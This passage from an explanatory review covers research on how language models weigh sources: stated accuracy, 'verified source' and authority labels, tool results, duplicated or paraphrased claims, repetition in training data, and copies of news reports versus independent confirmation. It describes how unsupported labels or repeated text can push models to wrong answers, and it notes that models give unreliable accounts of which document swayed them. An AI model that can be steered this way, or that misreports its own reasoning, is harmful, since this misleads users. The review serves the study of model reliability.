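A prompt can also state a source's reliability directly. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models 5,000 difficult multiple-choice questions in five languages, first without a hint and then with a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X", where X was always wrong. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to X. The table gives these rates and each model's accuracy without a hint.

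| Model | Accuracy without hint (%) | Switched, 20% source | Switched, 50% source | Switched, 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.4 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Google's Gemma gave up more than half of its correct answers to the 90% source. This makes it look the most gullible model here, but responding to a stated 90% is not in itself an error. Suppose the model and the source make unrelated mistakes, each spread evenly over the wrong options. When they disagree, the odds that the source is right rather than the model are the source's odds of being right divided by the model's. Gemma was right 59.4% of the time, or odds of about 1.5, and a 90% source has odds of 9, so the source's answer is about six times as likely to be right as Gemma's. The ratio is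 about 0.7 for a 50% source and 0.2 for a 20% source. Gemma should therefore usually defer to the 90% source and keep its own answer against the other two, and its behaviour follows this pattern.

The calculation uses Gemma's average accuracy, but the model may be much surer of some answers than of others. If it has good reason to be 95% sure of an answer, it should keep it even against a 90% source. The switching rates cover only questions that Gemma first got right, which probably include many of those it was surest of, so Ravikiran and Vohra don't claim that it deferred too much. The source's accuracy is also only stated in the prompt. Gemma had no reason to doubt it here, but anyone writing a web page can claim any accuracy.

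Qwen3-32B's results are much harder to defend. It followed a usually wrong source about as often as a usually right one, and no single level of confidence in its own answers would justify both. GPT-5.4 also barely responded to the percentage, but it rarely switched answers at all. By the same calculation, a 90% source is about ten times as likely to be right as GPT-5.4 when they disagree, so the model may have relied on the source too little. But its low switching rates are hard to interpret because Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often an irrelevant sentence would have led it to the same wrong option.

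The models deferred more on questions where they had more reason for doubt. In English, wrong hints attributed to various people or to another AI changed 6.6% of correct answers when all three other models had also answered correctly, and 27.8% when none had.

### Experts, verified sources and assertive wording

Readers more often have a description of a source, such as a job title, than a percentage for its reliability. Ravikiran and Vohra also attributed the wrong option to "a subject expert" or to "most people who saw this question". Averaged over all the models and languages, models abandoned 41.1% of their correct answers when the wrong option was attributed to the expert and 12.5% when it was attributed to the majority. When the expert's choice was correct, the models chose it 84.9% of the time, compared with an accuracy of 49.2% without a hint. Deferring to experts would therefore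 improve accuracy on these questions if experts were usually right.

The experiment also included a student, but the student "guessed" an option, whereas the expert and the majority "chose" one. If a model followed the student less often, the reason could be either the student's status or the admission of guessing. Both apparently had little effect on Qwen3-32B, which followed the student 34.7% of the time and the expert 37.0%.

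Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked models trivia questions with two possible answers and added notes that endorsed the wrong one. The weakest note read "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y", the next read "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y", and the strongest read "According to the verified source, it is X". All five models in this comparison followed the weakest note least often and the strongest most often. But the wording became more assertive as the source became more authoritative, with "might be" changing to "is", so a model that responded only to assertiveness could have produced the same ranking.

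More detailed results suggest that the label mattered more than the tone in Gemma-4-26B. The model answered 10% of the questions wrongly with no note, about 13% after a hedged note and 21% after an assertive one. The error rate was 66% when a weakly phrased note mentioned a verified source, and 67% with the most authoritative phrasing.

The "verified source" note barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro but overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers in the other seven models that Kumar and Chopra tested. The word "verified" implies that someone has checked the claim, so a model that takes it at face value has some reason to defer. But nothing in the prompt supported the word, and anyone can write it on a web page. Gemini's near-total resistance isn't necessarily ideal either, because a model that ignores all such notes would also miss corrections. These rates cover only wrong notes, so they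 don't show whether Gemini would also ignore correct ones.

### Authority and the quality of evidence

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied a source's authority separately from the quality of its evidence. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then read a claim that contradicted its view and rated the original claim again. The contrary claim came from an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology or the World Health Organization (WHO). The evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a randomised trial of 8,200.

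The contrary claim stayed the same in all 16 combinations, so more authoritative sources did not make bolder claims. However, the descriptions of the evidence became more assertive as its quality rose. The pilot study found that two things "may be loosely associated", while the trial was "establishing a direct causal link".

The models changed their ratings least on clearly false claims, such as one that 5G signals sever bonds in human DNA. They changed their ratings more on overstated claims and on what Qi and Lerman call absolutist claims, which are broadly reasonable but allow no exceptions. One absolutist claim is that walking 10,000 steps a day brings "zero additional" benefit over 7,500.

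For the absolutist claims, greater source authority probably made the contrary claims more persuasive. An appendix to the study instead describes authority as backfiring, with models holding more firmly to their original view as the source became more authoritative. But the main text reports persuasion with no consistent backfire, and the detailed results show average movement towards the contrary claim in 13 of the 16 pairings of a model with an absolutist claim. The appendix seems to rely on the raw change in rating, which fell as authority rose. A lower rating would be backfire if the model began by disagreeing with the claim, but it means the source persuaded the model if it began by agreeing, as seems likely for broadly reasonable claims.

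Qi and Lerman's main measure is poorly suited to showing how much authority matters. It divides the change in rating by the product of the authority and evidence levels, each numbered from 1 to 4, so a one-point change counts 16 times as much after a Reddit user's pilot study as after a WHO trial. They also compared high- and low-authority sources directly when the evidence was weak. On the absolutist claims, GPT-4o changed its rating more for the higher authority in at least half of these comparisons, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did so in at most a quarter. On a claim about ice baths, a Reddit user with a pilot study shifted Llama's rating, and neither the professor nor the WHO shifted it further with weak evidence.

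### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

The previous section treated sycophancy as weak evidence about how a model handles documents. Kumar and Chopra tested both behaviours by presenting the same wrong answer either with the "verified source" note or from a user who introduced it with "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". The source raised GPT-5.4's error rate by 34.5 points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. The error rate of xAI's Grok 4.20 rose by 79.6 points with the source and 0.8 with the user. The gap was much smaller in some other models, including Qwen3.5-27B.

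This comparison again mixes authority with assertiveness, because the user is only "pretty sure". The two statements were also in different places in the prompt. In a later test, Kumar and Chopra removed both differences. They described the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user" and quoted the same flat statement. Three models still leaned further towards the wrong answer when it came from the source, by 20, 34 and 50 points. Assertive wording therefore can't explain the whole gap. However, the labels differ in stated expertise as well as in role, since only the source is called a verified expert.

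Kumar and Chopra also examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent text. They compared activations with and without a wrong answer from a source to find a pattern associated with following sources, and found one for users in the same way. They then removed each pattern while the model ran. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6.

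OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar separation. In OLMo-3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI, removing the user pattern left deference to sources unchanged, but removing the source pattern also cut agreement with users by 37.2 points. In a fourth model, removing an unrelated control pattern reduced deference to sources just as much, so the test was inconclusive. On this evidence, a developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with users can't assume that it will also stop deferring to documents.

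A claim of verification had less effect in a retrieved document than in a note beside the question. Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong answer 84.9% of the time when the claim was in the note and 41.0% when it was in a document, compared with 98.4% and 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Experiments with short notes may therefore overstate how readily an agent would accept the same claim on a web page, although the effect in documents was still large.

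### Tool results and plain text

An agent receives most of its sources as tool results, which reach the model in a message format that links them to the model's request. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether the format itself makes a claim more persuasive to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code assigned to a fictional item or abstain. The conversation contained a wrong code, either in a tool result or in an earlier statement by the assistant.

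Claude adopted the wrong code from the tool result in 14 of 24 trials and from the assistant's statement in none of 22. When Bronder repeated the comparison four days later, the figures were 7 and 0 out of 24. But the user had told the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result satisfied that request, so the model may have been following the instruction rather than treating the tool-result format as more authoritative.

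Bronder therefore ran a third study, in which the user announced two records in advance. One arrived as a tool result and the other as plain text, both just before the final question. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it, and in all 60 when the plain text did. Plain text can be just as persuasive, then, when the user presents it as part of the task. But both rates were so close to 100% that the study had little room to detect an advantage for tool results, which might still appear when the evidence is more evenly balanced.

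Nothing in the conversation contradicted the code, so adopting it was not clearly poor judgment. A better test of judgment is whether the model responds to a warning. In one version of the first study, Bronder added ten fields to the tool result, one of which marked the record as unchecked. The model couldn't tell trials with a wrong code from those with a correct one, so they can reasonably be counted together. It gave the record's code in 25 of 36 trials without the extra fields and in 18 of 36 with them. The difference could be due to chance, and if it isn't, any of the ten fields might have caused it.

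In a separate run, Claude also had a tool for checking the code against a reliable source. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and gave the correct code every time. Bronder's instructions had invited it to check, so the run doesn't show whether it would have checked without being prompted.

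## Does repeating a claim make a model more likely to accept it?

Experimenters use "repetition" for at least three things: showing a model the same text twice, showing it one argument in several rewordings, and showing it more sources on one side of a question than on the other. Only the extra sources can add evidence, so an experiment that doesn't separate these cases can't show whether a model that follows the more frequent claim has made a mistake.

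Repeating a claim word for word doesn't always make a model more likely to accept it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared a wrong answer printed as a bare line with the same answer attributed to named speakers. One bare line moved the model to the wrong answer 91.6% of the time, but six identical lines did so only 74.7% of the time. With named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one to 62.7% for six, still below the rate for six bare lines. A column of identical lines may look like a fault in the prompt. The rates in this experiment differ from those in the study's main tests, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the extra copies clearly didn't help.

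### Which sources models prefer

Models often neglect records of a source's accuracy, as the previous section showed, but they do prefer some kinds of source over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether repetition can override that preference.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models from four families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset. By changing one attribute at a time, such as a person's date of birth, they produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting records in which both versions were equally plausible. Each model saw the two records as tables and chose between the conflicting values. Because the entities were fictional, the models couldn't answer from prior knowledge.

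Each pair appeared once without sources and once with an invented source for each table, such as a government agency for one and a social media user for the other. If A is the value backed by the source of interest, the measure is:

source preference = P(A with sources shown) − P(A without sources shown)

P(A) is the probability the model gives A, divided by the total probability it gives the two options. Suppose a model gives A 55% when the tables have no sources, and 70% when a newspaper backs A and a private individual backs the alternative. Its preference for the newspaper is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the no-source figure removes any preference for A that the model had for other reasons. Schuster and colleagues also ran each pair in both orders to balance out the effect of position.

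All 13 models preferred a value with a named source to one marked "No source available". In the models' combined ranking, government came first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

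Asking directly which source was more credible usually gave a stronger preference in the same direction (139 of 195 comparisons), but reversed the preference in 38. Schuster and colleagues used the ranking as a baseline for measuring the effect of repetition. They don't claim that it is correct. Governments can be wrong, and an individual may know more about a subject than a newspaper does.

### Two sources or the same text twice

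Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a conflicting value from social media. They strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far each one moved the source preference from its level without any repetition or majority. The averages in the preprint are:

| Support for the social media value | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
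| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

In the first two arrangements, the same two users back the same value, so a reader who weighs sources should treat them alike. But every model favored the social media value when it appeared in two tables, and the models favored the government's value when one table named both users.

Printing the table twice under one user's name had nearly the same effect as adding a second user. All of the 13 models except Llama-3.1-70B then preferred the social media value. Most of the effect of adding a second user therefore seems to come from the repeated text, though an experiment with only the two-user version would have suggested that models follow the majority.

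Repetition also helped claims with no source. In most models, printing a table labeled "No source available" twice reversed the earlier preference for a named source. The effect was larger when neither claim had a source, so the models still gave source labels some weight.

These models had to choose an option immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and could not abstain. A model that reasons first might notice that two tables are identical. The result applies most directly to systems that retrieve several passages and ask the model for a quick answer, and less directly to an agent that reasons about its sources in writing before reporting.

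### Reducing the effect

Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify which sources supported each option and assess their credibility before deciding. This moved preferences back towards the government, but in most cases didn't fully restore the original ranking. The effect was larger when the same text was repeated than when two different users made the claim, which is appropriate because a second user may be real evidence.

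Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's small Gemma-3-4B, training it further on a narrower task. An unchanged copy served as the teacher. The trained copy learned to match the teacher's preferences when no table was repeated, and to keep those same preferences when one was. In the published version of the paper, they report that this method reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. In the first version, these figures were 99.8% and 88.8%.

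Even the lower figures suggest that a model can learn not to be swayed by duplicates. Schuster and colleagues concede that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in their setting. Deletion is harder on the web, where copies differ in wording and two similar pages may come from people who each checked the facts.

### Reworded arguments

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested rewording with text from real web pages. The dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents. Naphade used GPT-4o to write the questions, searched Google for both sides of each question, and took the most relevant paragraph from each page. Two models labelled which side each document supported. Naphade checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 99.

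Naphade tested repetition on 200 randomly chosen questions. The model first answered from prior knowledge, then received up to ten documents opposing its answer. These were either distinct documents or reworded versions of a single document. The table shows how often the model changed its answer and, when it did, how many documents it took on average.

| Model | Flipped, distinct (%) | Documents needed | Flipped, paraphrased (%) | Documents needed |
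|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 1.52 | 76.5 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 1.44 | 75.6 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 1.27 | 69.8 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 1.34 | 73.7 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers in all four models, by 6.4 to 11.9 points, and Naphade concludes that redundancy can persuade more than diversity. But it also took more paraphrases to flip an answer, which is odd if they are more persuasive.

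The averages are partly misleading because they cover only answers that flipped, so a few late flips can raise them. If paraphrases flipped 62.9% of Llama's answers exactly as fast as distinct documents did, the other 6.9% would have to flip after about five paraphrases each to produce the average of 1.67. Such late flips are possible, but they don't fully explain the higher average for paraphrases. Naphade's curves for Llama show that distinct documents flipped more answers when the model had read only one or two, and that paraphrases overtook them later.

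Any lead after one document can't be due to diversity, because neither set contains any repetition yet. The two conditions must have differed in some other way. Perhaps the rewriting made the text less convincing, or the document chosen for paraphrasing was weaker than average.

The supply of documents may also have favoured paraphrases. GroupQA has an average of about 4.6 documents on each side of a question, but a model can paraphrase a document any number of times. If the distinct documents ran out after four or five and the paraphrases continued to ten, the paraphrases had more chances to flip the answer. In an appendix, Naphade describes the curves for all four models more cautiously, saying that paraphrases often match or approach the power of distinct documents.

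The evidence that paraphrases persuade *more* than separate documents is therefore fairly weak, but there is better evidence that models double count them. Ten versions of one document contain only one document's worth of evidence, so any answer that will flip should flip at the first version. The averages of 1.67 to 2.24 show that some flipped only at the second or later. A few of these answers may have been so close to flipping that any extra text would have changed them, but a model that properly discounted rewordings would still show a much lower rate for paraphrases than for independent documents, and none of the four did.

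It is also unclear how independent the distinct documents were. Web pages on contested questions often draw on the same studies, and GroupQA doesn't record each page's sources.

### When the documents disagree

Naphade repeated the test after first giving the model one document on each side. Models then switched sides less often and needed more documents to do so. In Llama-3.1-70B, extra paraphrases lost their effect faster than extra distinct documents did, but in some of the smaller models paraphrases were still more persuasive. Retrieving opposing pages may therefore protect some models against repetition, but a developer couldn't rely on it for all of them.

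Asking the models to reason step by step changed their average probabilities by less than half a percentage point. Naphade takes this to mean that reasoning doesn't correct the bias. But the models were asked to reason only after giving a first answer, and a model's first answer may sway its later reasoning. The test is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer, as many now do.

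Naphade also reports that larger models changed their probabilities less, with Llama-3.1-70B shifting by only 0.7 points. This figure is supposed to be the average size of the change in either direction. But it also equals the difference between Llama's average probability of "yes" before reading (68.1%) and after (68.8%), where changes in opposite directions cancel out. An average change that small is hard to reconcile with Llama flipping its answer on 12.1% of questions, so I consider this weak evidence that documents influence larger models less.

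Order also had a small effect. With one document on each side, models kept their original answer more often when the document that agreed with it came first. In Llama-3.1-70B, this raised the chance of keeping the answer by 3.5%.

### Which document made the difference?

Asking a model which source decided its answer may not reveal double counting. For 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn and recorded which removal changed the probability most. The model named that document only 26% of the time.

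Guessing among about nine documents would succeed around 11% of the time, so the model's answers were better than chance. The test is also hard when documents overlap. If five pages make the same argument, removing any one may change almost nothing, and tiny differences then decide which counts as the most influential. Still, a model's own account of which page convinced it is unreliable evidence of how it used its sources.

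### A rise in truth ratings or in all ratings

A model that rates a repeated statement as truer might be showing the illusory truth effect, or it might be showing the mere exposure effect, a general rise in liking or other ratings for anything it has seen before. To tell the two apart, experimenters also ask for ratings of qualities other than truth.

Griffin and colleagues did this in their experiment with GPT-3, using ratings of interest, sentiment and importance. They fitted a line to the ratings of each statement:

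rating after exposure = rating without exposure + offset + tilt × (rating without exposure − 3.5)

The offset is the change for a statement that starts in the middle of the six-point scale. The tilt shows whether the change is larger or smaller for statements that start higher. GPT-3's offset for truth was 0.54 points, as reported earlier. Its offsets for interest (−0.20), sentiment (0.03) and importance (0.00) were not significantly different from zero. The human participants showed the same pattern. GPT-3's tilt for truth was negative, so statements it already rated as true gained less.

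This clear result doesn't seem to hold for newer models. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, told four small models to act as social media users and showed them five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other posts appeared once. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale, with the feeds still in its context. The table shows the average difference in ratings between repeated and new statements, from about 336,000 ratings.

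| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues see a different pattern in each model. They attribute Gemma's ratings to an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most, and Qwen's to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings did not change reliably, and it rated repeated statements as slightly less interesting.

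How Gemma is classified depends on the method of comparison. For a statement that started mid-scale, repetition raised Gemma's importance rating by 0.88 points and its truth rating by 0.87 (at a temperature of one). The average increases differ because high ratings rose less than low ones, and the fitted lines imply that importance started at about 4.5 and truth at about 3.8. Truth ratings may have risen more only because they had more room to rise. By Griffin and colleagues' measure, Gemma looks more like Qwen than like GPT-3.

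Neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of repetitions. A post that asserts something is weak evidence for it, so a model could reasonably rate the statement a little higher after seeing it once. Bouleimen and colleagues compared five appearances with none, so their results don't show how much the four after the first added. The models had also commented on posts or reshared them, and may have been staying consistent with their own earlier reactions. Because they were playing a social media user, their ratings may also reflect how they expect such a person to respond.

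Ratings also depended on the surrounding posts. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation, roughly as much as differences between the statements. Repetition, the quality being rated and the choice of model together explained only 6.4%.

Text can make a model more willing to accept a claim that the text never mentions. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested models on nine groups of claims about wind energy after they had read passages on other subjects. Acceptance of the false claims rose in all five models, by about 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. It rose 14.2 points more for false claims than for matched true ones, so the models weren't just accepting everything more readily. An experimenter who compares answers before and after a repeated claim could mistake this change for an effect of repetition. Griffin and colleagues and Bouleimen and colleagues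 largely avoided the problem by having models rate new statements in the same context. GroupQA had no irrelevant documents for comparison, so some of its flips may have had little to do with the arguments in the documents.

### Repetition in training data

A claim can also be repeated in a model's training data, and training changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied this through continued pre-training, in which developers train an existing model on new text. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with one plausible falsehood, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the object that hockey players hit. They wrote both versions in many styles, including news reports and forum posts, and varied the proportion of false texts. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

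When 10% of the texts were false, the models favoured the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. The rate was 27 to 33% when half were false and above 55% when at least 90% were. According to the paper's abstract, over 55% of responses flip when 50 to 100% of the texts are false, but the detailed results support that figure only at the upper end of that range. When half the texts were false, the false answer was still less common than the true one, perhaps because the models' original training had already favoured the truth.

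A model's preference usually stayed stable over many steps and then switched quickly. When all the texts were false, the shift was visible after about 1,000 of 12,000 steps. Early in training, models could defend the false answers with coherent explanations. One justified the wrong atomic number for helium by stating that helium has four protons. With more training, these explanations broke down into loops and fragments, so the heaviest exposure damaged more than the targeted facts.

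Raising the share of false texts also lowered the share of true ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeating a falsehood from the effect of repeating the truth less often. The training text also contained only these 52 facts, whereas a real update would mix any false claim with much other material.

The false texts all agreed with one another, which probably made them more effective. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) explains why with simple arithmetic. If half the training texts give the correct answer and the rest are split evenly among five errors, a model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer 50% of the time and each error 10%. It therefore appears to prefer the truth when the correct answer is compared with any single error. If all the false texts make the same error, that error also appears 50% of the time,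 and the apparent preference disappears.

Rewording also plays a different role in training than in a prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence could recall and paraphrase it, but more repetition did not consistently improve their answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Models trained on varied examples did much better on those questions. A model trained on many pages that copy a false claim word for word might therefore be able to recite the claim but be less able to reason from it than a model trained on varied retellings. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, an exact duplicate in the prompt was enough to change the answer.

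Source labels may also work differently in training than in a prompt. They clearly influenced the models' choices when Schuster and colleagues included them in a prompt. But Ars Technica reported in *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) that models trained on documents labelling certain claims as false still showed belief in those claims 88.6% of the time on average. The belief persisted when the documents attributed the claims to an unreliable source.

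These differences are consistent with how prompting and training work. A prompt contains every copy of a claim, so the model could in principle detect that they match. In training, each copy adjusts the weights to make similar text more probable, and the model keeps no reliable record of how many copies there were or where they came from. Griffin and colleagues considered using fine-tuning to expose models to statements in their experiment, but rejected it because they thought it was more like learning facts at school than like meeting a statement again a few minutes later. A model's resistance to duplicates in search results is therefore weak evidence about how repeated claims would affect it in training.

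## Can models tell copies from independent confirmation?

News outlets often publish the same story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched for near-copies in 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. Their detector split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words, then linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least about 60% of their combined runs. It linked 18.9% of the articles to at least one other.

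The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so the partners of many copies were missing, and the detector misses reworded stories. The detector also made false matches. Of 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled with help from an AI assistant, 27 shared only boilerplate such as login pages. Deleting repeated lines before the comparison removed most of these errors, but the share of linked articles stayed at 18.9%. Of the other 123 pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and most of the rest shared licensed material or a press release.

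### Three reports from one source

Metales and colleagues then tested whether four models discount copies. They wrote claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", and presented each as a one-sentence report from one or more invented outlets. The models had to label each claim true or false. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that the models accepted.

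| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Five copies | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| Ten copies | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Ten copies, with the same note | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |

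The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as these false ones. They could hardly distinguish the two, because a claim about an invented person is "true" only if it matches the experimenters' list of facts, which the models had never seen. The rates therefore show how much reported evidence each model required, but show little about its ability to detect lies.

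After seeing two extra copies of a report, Meta's Llama 3.2 changed its answer to "true" for 52 of the 80 claims and Microsoft's phi4 did so for 55. Neither model changed any answer the other way. Gemini Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so its acceptance rate could rise by at most seven percentage points. The rise in Gemini Pro's rate could be due to chance.

Acceptance fell again in Llama and phi4 with five and ten copies. A longer prompt might explain the drop in Llama, whose acceptance also fell to 40% when the three copies were mixed with seven reports on other subjects. Phi4's acceptance stayed at 93% in that test. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but leaving those out raises its acceptance only from 50% to 61%. A long column of identical sentences may look suspicious or faulty, which might also explain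 why six identical lines persuaded a model less often than one in the earlier experiment.

The rise from one report to three copies may not be a mistake, because the prompt doesn't identify the matching sentences as copies. Three reporters who each looked up a person's birthplace could easily write the same short sentence. The note identifies the reports as reprints of one wire story, so a model that relies on it should respond to three copies exactly as it responds to one report.

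By this standard, Llama and phi4 clearly double counted. With the note in the prompt, Llama accepted 74% of the claims, up from 6% after a single report, and phi4 accepted 82%, up from 21%. Gemini Flash came closer to the standard with three copies, but its acceptance dropped to 20% with ten, although seven more reprints of the same story should change nothing. Gemini Pro overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report but none with the note, and it also rejected every true claim about invented people.

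Gemini Pro looks better in another run, where the models could also answer "unsure". It gave this answer to 89% of the claims after one report and to all of them after copies with the note, so it treated the copies much like the single report. But copies without the note had a strong effect, raising the share of claims Pro called true from 11% after one report to 59% after three copies. Forcing a choice between true and false had hidden most of this effect.

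All four models answered with little or no written reasoning, and Gemini Pro ran with its smallest reasoning allowance. The results therefore apply most directly to quick automated checks. A newer model that first works through where the reports came from might do better.

### What the judges responded to

Further tests varied the outlets, the wording and the information about provenance. The table again gives the percentage of false claims that models accepted when given three reports.

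| Three reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, all from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Copies, with a false note that they are independent | 75 | 84 | 95 | 69 |
| Copies, with a table giving their shared origin | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Different wordings, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |
| Copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69 | 55 | 100 | 50 |

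Llama responded to the number of outlet names. Three copies from one outlet persuaded it no more often than a single report, while three copies from three outlets persuaded it 71% of the time. In phi4, both repetition and additional outlets raised acceptance. These results partly differ from Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeating a table under one user's name had nearly the same effect as adding a second user. Different outlets can carry the same story, so neither Llama nor phi4 used the outlet names well.

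Gemini Pro was more sensitive to wording. It accepted all the claims when the three reports were worded differently, and 76% when they were identical. Different wording is a reasonable sign of independence in ordinary news, since separate reporters seldom write identical articles. But Metales and colleagues wrote all three versions themselves, and nobody had gathered the information separately. Anyone could make a single report look independently confirmed by rewording it.

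Telling Gemini Pro in a note that different wordings came from one story cut acceptance from 100% to 36%, but telling it that identical copies were independent did not raise acceptance. This asymmetry is fairly safe when the danger is a repeated lie. However, a mistaken or malicious note could make the model reject true news that several reporters had confirmed.

A table listing the same original wire story for each report, with no instruction about how to count the reports, reduced acceptance more than the note did in Llama and Gemini Flash, and almost as much in Gemini Pro. Neither affected phi4. The effect of independence also varied widely across the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Famous names did not make copies more persuasive. In phi4 and Gemini Pro they reduced acceptance, perhaps because identical sentences from three rival news organisations look like copying.

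### Why the text alone cannot settle the question

A better model could avoid many of these errors, but no model can always tell from matching reports whether one author copied another. Bara (2026) proves a version of this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, named after the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each of two reports is right 70% of the time. Both reports support the claim. As in the earlier 65% example, a copy leaves the probability where it was, here at 70%, while an independent report raises it, here to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%. For any accuracy p above one half, the two correct answers are:

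if the second report is a copy: p

if the second report is independent: p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The reports are the same whether they are independent or one copies the other, so a rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy must give the same answer in both cases. The correct answer is about 84.5% for independent reports and 70% for a copy, so a rule that gives either figure is off by about 14.5 points in the other case. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 77.2%, which is off by about 7.2 points either way. Choosing at random between answers can't reduce the average error below 7.2 points in both cases.

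A rule can still be right on average despite this result. If half of all second reports are copies, a reader who knows that rate but can't identify the copies should put the probability at about 75.3%. That answer is correct given what the reader knows, though it is too high for the copies and too low for the independent reports. Bara also accepts that similarity can help reveal copying. Two long articles with the same sentences in the same order almost certainly share an origin. Copies are much harder to identify when the claims are short, as in the experiment above, or when the text has been rewritten.

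Bara also ran an experiment on a program that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations. Each set of four reports came from either one document or four. After a language model had produced the estimates, Bara replaced its explanations with standard text in either similar or different vocabulary. Switching from similar to different vocabulary added 1.43 groups on average, while moving from one document to four added only 0.04, an increase that could be due to chance.

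This shows that changes in wording can fool such a program, but the documents were almost certain to have only a tiny effect. The replacement text contained nothing from the original explanations, so the program could not tell from it how many documents there were. The experiment illustrates the theorem well but does not show how often a grouping program would fail on ordinary reports.

### What provenance adds

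Information about provenance can show whether two reports are independent when their text does not. If a reliable record shows that the second author used only the first report, the second report should not change the reader's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. If the record shows that both authors used the same document, their errors may be related, but the reader still needs to know how much each author took from it.

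Two people who read the same long document may notice different things, so their reports can contain more information together than either does alone. Bara models this with numerical estimates that contain two kinds of error. One is in the document and affects every reader, while the other comes from reading it and differs from one reader to the next. The average of m readings then has this error variance, a measure of how far it tends to fall from the truth:

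variance = document error + reading error / m

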